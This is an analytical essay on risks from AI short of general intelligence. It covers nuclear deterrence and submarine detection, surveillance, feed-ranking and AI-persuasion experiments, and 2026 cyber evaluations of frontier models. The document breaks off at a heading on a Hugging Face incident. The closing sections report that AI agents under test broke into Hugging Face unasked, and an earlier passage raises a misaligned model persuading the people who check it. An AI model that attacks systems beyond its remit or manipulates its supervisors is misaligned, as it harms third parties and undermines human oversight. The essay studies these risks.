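A biological attack takes many steps, and a narrow system usually helps with only some of them. Nuclear deterrence could be more vulnerable to narrow AI, because much of it depends on rivals failing at one task, finding each other's hidden weapons. Narrow AI is good at searching noisy data for faint patterns, so a good enough detector might change relations between the great powers without general intelligence.

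### Finding weapons that hide

A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If both sides can be sure of delivering one, attacking first is suicidal. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the networks through which leaders order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop any surviving missiles.

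Rivals know where each other's missile silos are, so nuclear states rely heavily on mobile weapons to ensure they could retaliate after a first strike. The United States has submarines and bombers as well as silos, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If AI removed that protection, strong states could again coerce weak ones on matters of survival.

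Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with the sea around them. But a steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a faint wake that satellite radar might pick up. AI could make submarines easier to find by combining these weak signals with sonar and readings from underwater drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the possible result a "transparent ocean".

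Finding mobile launchers is closer to what machine learning already does, since satellites and other sensors collect more data than analysts can examine. The software would not have to locate each launcher exactly, because in most published models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. A smaller area takes fewer warheads.

### Four submarines

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker finds each one independently with probability p. The chance of finding all four is p⁴. A larger fleet makes the task harder:

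| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all four | Chance of finding all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 50% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |

If better sensing raises the chance of finding each submarine from 10% to 90%, the attacker is about 6,600 times as likely to find all four. But at 90% the attacker still misses at least one about a third of the time. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor probably rules out any meaningful victory. For a 99% chance of finding all four, the attacker would need a 99.75% chance of finding each.

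The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a breakthrough in sensing would probably work against every submarine of the same design. If detection succeeded or failed for the whole fleet together, an attacker with a 10% chance against each submarine would also have a 10% chance against all four, a thousand times the figure in the table. The table's figures are also for an attacker that strikes at a random moment, but an attacker could wait for a day when all four are visible. If each submarine had an independent 10% chance of being visible each day, the chance of at least one such day in a year would be about 3.6%. At 90%, all four would be visible on about two days in three.

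Both corrections help the attacker, but the attacker still has to know that all four contacts are real. A defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, build dummy launchers and jam sensors. The attacker must then destroy everything almost simultaneously. Fearon's main objection is that nobody can rehearse such a strike. It would have thousands of uncertain steps, and he doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success without a realistic test. Lalwani makes the same point by asking whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty.

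Submarines are also only some of the targets. If the same country had 100 mobile launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of finding each one, it would have a 37% chance of finding them all. If it also had a 90% chance of finding each of the four submarines, its chance of finding every launcher and submarine would be 24%. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

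### Whether AI could make a first strike feasible

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such a strike is physically possible but has been too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could make it ten times cheaper for the country with the best AI to develop and build military hardware. That country might then afford a dense constellation of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop surviving missiles. A rival with weaker AI would struggle to pay for countermeasures.

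Pimpale's own figures, taken from the accounts of two rocket companies, support a saving smaller than tenfold. Costs other than research and administration make up 31% to 51% of the companies' spending. If AI made research and administration free but left the other costs unchanged, hardware would become two to three times cheaper. Bottlenecks limit the gains in drug development in the same way. A tenfold saving would also require large cuts in production and component costs. Pimpale expects some of these cuts, because production includes office work and much of a component's price covers design and testing.

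His example of missile defence has a similar gap. In it, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile.

Even if he is right, the savings would come from AI that does the work of electrical, mechanical and computer engineers, so his argument is mainly about general-purpose systems. A narrow detector would be one component of the project, and general-purpose AI would make the rest affordable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly notes that general systems could speed up progress in narrow military AI.

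But Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and underwater drones used to hunt submarines can also protect them. Winter-Levy reports Stefanick's conclusion that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Fearon adds that defenders have cheap options that don't require advanced AI. They could hide small nuclear devices inside an enemy's territory, as smugglers hide drugs, or move submarines into large inland lakes.

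These replies assume that the defender has time to react. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally recognise, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. A faster change might leave a more dangerous gap before the defender adapts, and Lalwani grants that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation. On present evidence, though, a narrow system looks unlikely to disarm a major nuclear power by itself, because too many separate things would have to work at the same time.

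### Striking first out of fear

In peacetime, a leader would need to be nearly certain that a first strike would disarm the enemy before starting a nuclear war. In a crisis, a leader who believes the other side is about to attack may settle for much less. Suppose he expects to lose 50 cities if he waits and 10 if he strikes first. He might strike first even though losing 10 cities would be a catastrophe. A detector that finds three out of four submarines wouldn't let either side disarm the other, but it could make striking first look better than waiting to both.

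Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and that mutual fear in an intense crisis is the greater danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that states might become quick to launch even if their worries about a first strike were unjustified. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and each expect to win. Pimpale expects states to respond by expanding their arsenals, shortening decision times and relying more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed.

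In nuclear deterrence, a narrow AI system could have irreversible effects without working especially well, because a government would only have to believe that the system left its weapons no longer safe from attack. But that government can respond by making its forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the tension. The danger is greatest while one side believes it is vulnerable and has not yet fixed the problem.

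### Autonomous weapons and automated decisions

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. It is harder to confirm that a weapon acted autonomously than to confirm that a strike happened, because a video can show a drone hitting an aircraft but not whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

Ukraine recently smuggled weapons deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed strategic bombers. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel's recent Operation Rising Lion combined intelligence, unconventional operations and ordinary forces to greatly reduce Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles in return. Both attacks are well established, but neither is evidence that software chose the targets, since people can plan such operations without it.

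CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers China's nuclear forces more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than a count of warheads suggests. The comparison with attacks on parked bombers and on Iran has limits. Bombers on an airfield are much easier to find than a submerged submarine. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israel could accept some missiles getting through, whereas an attacker who "greatly reduced" China's ability to retaliate might still lose several cities.

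*Against racing to AGI* describes how autonomous weapons could threaten deterrence directly, by attacking nuclear weapons or command centres especially quickly. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, worries that if both sides have fast automated systems, the result could be what he calls a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One side's system would react to a supposed threat, the other's would react to that reaction, and the fighting would escalate before leaders understood it. This is a structural harm, because both systems might be doing what their designers intended.

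The market crash shows that automated systems can produce rapid losses that nobody wanted, but it is weaker evidence about war. Traders let software act because they need to trade within fractions of a second, whereas a state with secure submarines can wait before retaliating. The likelihood of flash wars depends on how much authority armies give to automated systems.

There is a precedent for handing some nuclear decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leadership appeared to have been destroyed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for automation, though very few scholars support it. Fast missiles leave less time to respond, so a state that can respond automatically may be harder to disarm, and AI might also make early warning more accurate. But Rendall and colleagues point out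 that adversaries can manipulate AI systems and that officials may trust the systems too much. Weaker states that are losing ground might find automation especially attractive.

### Surveillance and permanent rule

Surveillance could have irreversible effects without a war. Secret police have always needed people to listen to calls and watch suspects, which limits how many citizens they can follow closely. AI that recognises faces and voices makes this work much cheaper.

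There is good evidence that governments have adopted such tools. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance spreading faster and to more countries than experts had generally realised. The governments using it ranged from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Private companies supply much of the technology. By 2021, more than 2,000 American police and fire departments reportedly had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business.

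These adoption figures show that states can watch more people, but they do not show that surveillance has kept in power a government that would otherwise have fallen. Testing that would require comparing similar regimes with and without the technology, or one regime before and after adopting it. Even then, governments that fear unrest may buy more cameras, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect.

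Repression would also have to be permanent and practically worldwide to be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance alone doesn't explain why a regime would survive economic failure, a disputed succession or defeat by a foreign power. A ruler also needs soldiers who will act on what the cameras show. Fearon mentions work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on coups in which an AI workforce, loyal to one person, might control armies of robots and drones. Many dictatorships have ended because ordinary people refused to carry out orders, and combining surveillance with autonomous weapons would remove that check. This argument is more complete than one about surveillance alone, but it depends on systems much more capable than a facial-recognition camera.

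### Existing AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect these harms in a diagram of paths from existing AI to existential risk. They hypothesize that documented effects of AI already make known existential risks more likely. One of the paths passes through AGI, but the others don't require it.

| Path | What the evidence supports | What remains a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states leads to war with nuclear or biological weapons | Governments and official advisers describe AI as a contest with rival powers | That this contest makes war more likely, and that humanity would never recover |
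| Rivalry leads developers to neglect safety, and then to unaligned AGI | Leading companies' policies say they may relax safeguards if competitors do | That relaxed safeguards would cause loss of control |
| Surveillance leads to a stable repressive regime | Many kinds of state have adopted AI surveillance | That it would make repression permanent |
| Damage to public information weakens responses to pandemics, climate change and other dangers | False claims spread widely online during the COVID-19 pandemic | That AI's contribution was large enough to change the outcome of an existential threat |

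The evidence about company policies comes from Brundage's description of the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025. The diagram has no separate path for cyberattacks, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think matter for existential risk mainly because they worsen relations between states.

The evidence is mostly about the beginning of each path, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think rivalry between states deserves particular attention because it affects five of their six sources of risk, while surveillance affects only one, but they call such comparisons speculative. The number of connections is a poor guide to importance, since one strong connection can matter more than five weak ones.

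As a rough illustration, suppose rivalry over AI raised the chance of a nuclear war between great powers this century from 10% to 12%, and 5% of such wars led to an existential catastrophe. Rivalry would then add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk in this way. If half of such wars did, it would add 1 percentage point. These figures are invented, and the share of wars that would lead to existential catastrophe is especially uncertain. It depends on whether smoke would block enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that could lead to widespread famine, and on whether the survivors could rebuild. For comparison, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. Ord's number is also a judgement, so the comparison can't settle priorities, but it shows that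 narrow military AI could be well worth working on while contributing much less existential risk than AGI.

If rivalry makes developers neglect AGI safety, then reducing that rivalry would lower both the chance of war and the chance of a misaligned AGI. This complicates the idea of moving effort from one problem to the other.

### What would make these systems safer

Some of the most useful measures against a first strike have little to do with AI research. Without a treaty, states can make submarines quieter, build decoys and add backup communications. These measures work whether the threat comes from a narrow detector or a general-purpose system.

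Arms control could cap radar satellites, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would agree to this, since it would give up an advantage and gain little. But the leading country might benefit from a cap if a frightened rival would otherwise put its missiles on higher alert.

Any such agreement would also be hard to check. Brundage thinks outside observers probably can't tell from visible signs whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, although a combination of special hardware and software might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using hardware to assure other states that a country's AI development won't undermine their nuclear deterrents. These methods couldn't easily verify a promise not to analyse satellite images, because that analysis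 takes far less computing power than training a leading model.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways of holding each other to it. A person with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is technically in control, but real control would require enough time to reject it and information from outside that system.

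Reliability testing matters most for early warning. A system that faced a million harmless events a year and dismissed 99.999% of them would still raise ten false alarms a year. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they must test the system on simulations, which an enemy will try to make misleading.

Alignment research produces methods for detecting errors, resisting manipulation and helping people supervise AI, which would be useful for a general-purpose model that advises commanders. These methods would do little about a submarine detector, which has no goals to align and becomes more destabilising as it gets more accurate. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator wants is already aligned with its user. Premise 3 is therefore largely right about sensing and surveillance, but not about AI that takes part in military decisions.

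## Recommendation and persuasion systems

Recommendation algorithms select and order the posts people see on social media. They are narrow systems because they do little else, but they already reach billions of people. If wide reach were enough to make a narrow system transformative, these algorithms should be transformative.

### How a feed ranks posts

Social media platforms used to show posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most now rank posts separately for each user. Companies differ in the details, but the process usually goes like this:

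1. The system collects candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like each post, share it, reply to it or keep watching.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.
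5. It records what the user does next, and the company uses these records to train later versions of the model.

Suppose a company's ranking formula gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from the user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insulting political post has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 and is shown first. The formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. It also ignores whether the user would have preferred the photo and whether society would be better off without the quarrel.

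If the developer wants only engagement, this feed works as intended. It still fails the user, so it is misaligned in one of the two senses the definition of alignment allows. A narrow system can therefore pursue the wrong goal without planning or understanding what a quarrel is.

Some evidence suggests that what users engage with differs from what they want. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensational, moralising and hostile posts received more engagement, and one in which political tweets recommended by Twitter made users angry or sad. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that the most hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts got more than posts on other subjects.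 An algorithm that maximises engagement might therefore promote political posts in general more than hostile ones.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Related experiments limited reshared posts, showed users less content from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements, and these changes had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

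*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

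Switching the algorithm on made users more conservative on several current issues. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 25.2%, compared with 19.6% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. On an index of all the policy and current events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between parties changed measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

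A likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed would have had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than people who never switched. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, since people who had chosen a chronological feed might react differently to a ranked one. The attitude changes came mainly from Republicans and independents.

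Gauthier and colleagues also found that news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, which had a larger share of posts from entertainers and political activists. The conservative tilt is specific to X in 2023 and may depend on its owner, so other platforms could push opinion in another direction or not at all.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

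Two further experiments used browser extensions to reorder people's feeds before they saw them. Piccardi and colleagues studied 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). They left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

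Users who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both intervals nearly reach zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because reducing and increasing exposure had opposite effects. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. This gives a sense of scale, but the national change has lasted and nobody knows whether the experimental one did.

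Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the same election. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of five new rankings. The first promoted posts that showed qualities like curiosity and compassion, the second also demoted insults and outrage, and the third added news from reliable sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones that both sides were likely to find valuable.

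On average, the five new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarization need not conflict with a platform's business. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, and that the researchers don't know why X was different.

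### What short experiments miss

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept the old ones, so politicians and journalists went on writing for the old algorithm. They would have reason to write differently if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, which is partly why Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. Their extension also couldn't alter feeds in phone apps.

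A randomised experiment can also miss an effect that reaches its control group. Suppose ranked feeds led politicians to be more aggressive, and their speeches then made the whole country more hostile. People with and without ranked feeds would hear the same speeches, so comparing them would show no difference even if feeds had caused all the increase in hostility. Measuring such an effect would require comparing whole societies, which differ in many other ways.

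The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. But there is little evidence so far that small effects build up over time. The effect on polarization after months of new rankings was no larger than the effect after a week in the earlier experiment on X. This is weak evidence because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, but it makes it risky to estimate the effect over a decade by multiplying a weekly effect by the number of weeks.

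On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, feeds might count as narrowly transformative for the news. According to figures that Gauthier and colleagues cite, half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes. The change is less clearly irreversible, because a company could restore chronological feeds quickly, though people would keep many of the accounts and habits they had picked up. Small effects on many people can also decide a close election. But the measured effects are far smaller than what people expect from AGI, and researchers have not detected an impact on that scale despite the feeds' wide reach.

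### Losing control without AGI

AI that writes its own arguments and adapts them to each listener could be more powerful than a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether such systems might lead to "AI takeover without AGI or agency". The tools he considered included feeds, chatbots that argue with people, and "coaches" that tell a human what to say next.

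He argued that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, because weak versions of most of these tools already existed. He expected them to improve faster than people's defences, since software can quickly learn what works from millions of conversations. Political and religious movements would then use the tools to keep members and win new ones. The largest movements would have the most money and data, so a few powerful ideologies might displace many weaker ones. A society divided in this way would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks of advanced AI.

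Kokotajlo thinks the important date is when people can no longer reduce the risk from AI, which may come well before any AI takes over. He argues that persuasion tools could bring that date forward even if no system seeks power, which makes them a risk factor for a later catastrophe. He adds that they could also make wars and revolutions more likely.

He didn't expect this to happen quickly or completely. He thought defences would improve too, and that public reasoning would get somewhat but not massively worse. He put only a 5% chance on persuasion being a more important cause than AI alignment. He also doubted that much could be done about it, and asked mainly for someone to investigate. That is a good reason to fund some research on persuasion, but little reason to move most alignment funding there. He noted that people who expect AGI later, or who care less about alignment than he does,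 should be more enthusiastic about work on persuasion.

Some readers objected that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and he accepted that this was a good point. Readers also objected that new media such as print may become more truthful as more voices join in. He replied that science and business seem to reward truth in the long run, but religion and politics don't. He later called the phrase about AI takeover a mistake, although he thought an ideology that used AI to take over the world might count as an odd case of AI takeover.

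### Why manipulation might suit narrow AI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has examined the risks that remain if AI is neither general nor an agent. He gives three reasons to think that developers could train a narrow system to manipulate people:

- Many people can give detailed feedback, so developers can collect a lot of data.
- The task is fairly isolated, because manipulating one person doesn't depend much on the rest of the world.
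- Human psychology changes slowly, so the data doesn't go out of date.

He thinks such a system might be very good at emotional manipulation even if it couldn't out-argue people in general. Political campaigns might use weak versions on whole populations, which he calls AI propaganda. Interest groups might aim stronger versions at particular politicians, which he calls mind-hacking.

Ngo expects ordinary defences to deal with much of the second problem. A system that tries to take over someone's judgement has to behave unusually at some point, and software could flag this even if it couldn't tell a synthetic face from a real one. Politicians and other powerful people would be the most valuable targets, so they would have a strong reason to ban the technology. If people turn out to be very vulnerable, he expects protective tools to become as common as spam filters, though he is unsure whether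 they would be as effective.

He is less confident about propaganda, which is harder to ban and reaches people who are less likely to protect themselves. He thinks it could inflame divisions and help a would-be dictator justify extreme measures. He expects addictive AI to be, at worst, a large public health problem, since people can learn to avoid it. He also considers the risk that a single AI system running a vital service, such as the electrical grid, will fail. He thinks normal precautions will handle this, partly because people already distrust AI.

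He closes with four questions for thinking about narrow AI: what makes global totalitarianism more likely, what makes a great-power war more likely, what makes misuse of AI more likely or more harmful, and what could go wrong for AIs that matter morally or for software copies of human minds. None of these questions depends on whether a system is narrow. A general-purpose model could make any of the first three outcomes more likely, and persuasion could contribute to all three.

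### AI against expert persuaders

Kokotajlo and Ngo both lacked good measurements of how persuasive AI could be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide some in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

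| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 points |
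| AI | Written instructions | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and all groups except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI average.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted the shift in opinion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

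In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers whose firm had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation with an AI can therefore change what someone does that day, but is unlikely to change their mind permanently.

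### What the results mean for narrow persuasion

The persuaders in these experiments were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, not narrow systems. The researchers told them how to argue instead of training them specially for the task. The models could produce dozens of relevant claims on any of ten policy issues because they already contained a great deal of knowledge about the world. A system trained only to detect and exploit emotions would lack that knowledge.

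This counts against part of Ngo's argument, which treats manipulation as a task that developers can separate from other tasks. It doesn't refute his claim about narrow training, since the researchers didn't build a specialised manipulator for comparison. Months of flattery from an AI companion might also work differently from 14 minutes of policy argument. But on current evidence, the most persuasive system available is a general-purpose model, so the danger of persuasive AI only weakly supports premise 1, the claim that some narrow systems can matter as much as AGI.

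The results also make some of Ngo's defences look less useful. A filter might catch strange attempts at hypnosis, but a long, well-informed message looks much like a helpful one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Limits on access may help more. The AI needed several minutes of people's attention, which strangers on the internet often won't give without being paid, as the participants were. Platforms can also make users prove that they are human. Slowing the AI down would remove its lead over the best debaters, but one company could still hold millions of conversations at a champion's level.

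The rapid fading is the most important result for Kokotajlo's argument. An ideological group that wanted to use AI to keep its members would probably need the AI to keep talking to them. That may be feasible, since hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, but no one has shown that repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. If they do, whoever controls a popular chatbot could reach as many people as a feed does and influence each person more. Hackenburg and colleagues think power might then go to the companies that decide which views their models promote, although cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

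A misaligned model might also persuade the people responsible for checking it, so work on persuasion overlaps with work on AGI alignment. A funder who moved money from alignment to persuasion might pay for better limits on political chatbots, but would have less to spend on keeping models from using the same ability against their supervisors.

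## Cyberattack by general-purpose models in 2026

Premise 3 is that work on aligning AGI does little to reduce the risks from systems short of AGI. Cyberattacks test this premise more directly than persuasion does, because AI agents have already attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. General-purpose models had become much better at hacking over the previous year.

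### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill partly with short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

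AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that ends with full control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions could differ as much as this one and the April version did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version could not complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According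 to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI thinks this suggests that the gains are not limited to one family of models.

Finishing such a long attack requires high reliability at each step. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, a model would complete all 32 only 3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need about a 98.4% chance per step. These figures are only a rough guide, because models can retry a step that fails. A network attack happens entirely on computers, so one system can carry out every step, whereas a biological attack also requires someone with laboratory skills.

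The simulations were easier than many real targets. No defenders watched the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The test no longer measures the best models well, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

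### OpenAI's "Critical" level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, "High", in February.

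The designation rests largely on tests in which specialists directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

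An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was somewhat less alarming. It concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, and that attackers using it could put real systems at meaningful risk. But Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% for evasion, about the same as Sol's 51%. The two evaluations may have set different standards for what counts as hardened. Either way, Astra's designation is OpenAI's judgement about its own threshold, and doesn't show that the model could defeat every defence.

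### General models and specialised tools

Mythos Preview and Astra are general-purpose models that companies sell for office work and programming as well as security research. So hacking has not, so far, followed the pattern that Transformer expected, in which the first dangers come from systems that excel in only one field.

People have long built specialised systems to find software flaws. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest between programs that found and repaired flaws automatically, without using language models. The finalists in a later DARPA contest, which ended in 2025, combined language models with older methods of analysing programs. According to The Decoder, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, assessed Mythos Preview and confirmed its strength at analysing source code. The article also mentions GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5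 for security work.

The newer systems add a specialised layer to a general model. The layer can help a great deal, and AISI says its results understate what models can do with better supporting software. But the model supplies most of the skill, probably because an attacker must read unfamiliar code, understand how a network is organised and change plans when something fails, which are abilities also useful for ordinary programming. These results show that hacking is weak support for premise 1, because the systems that made it a pressing concern in 2026 were not narrow. They don't show that specialised systems are worse, since none of them compares a general model with a specialised system on the same targets.

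### What happened at Hugging Face

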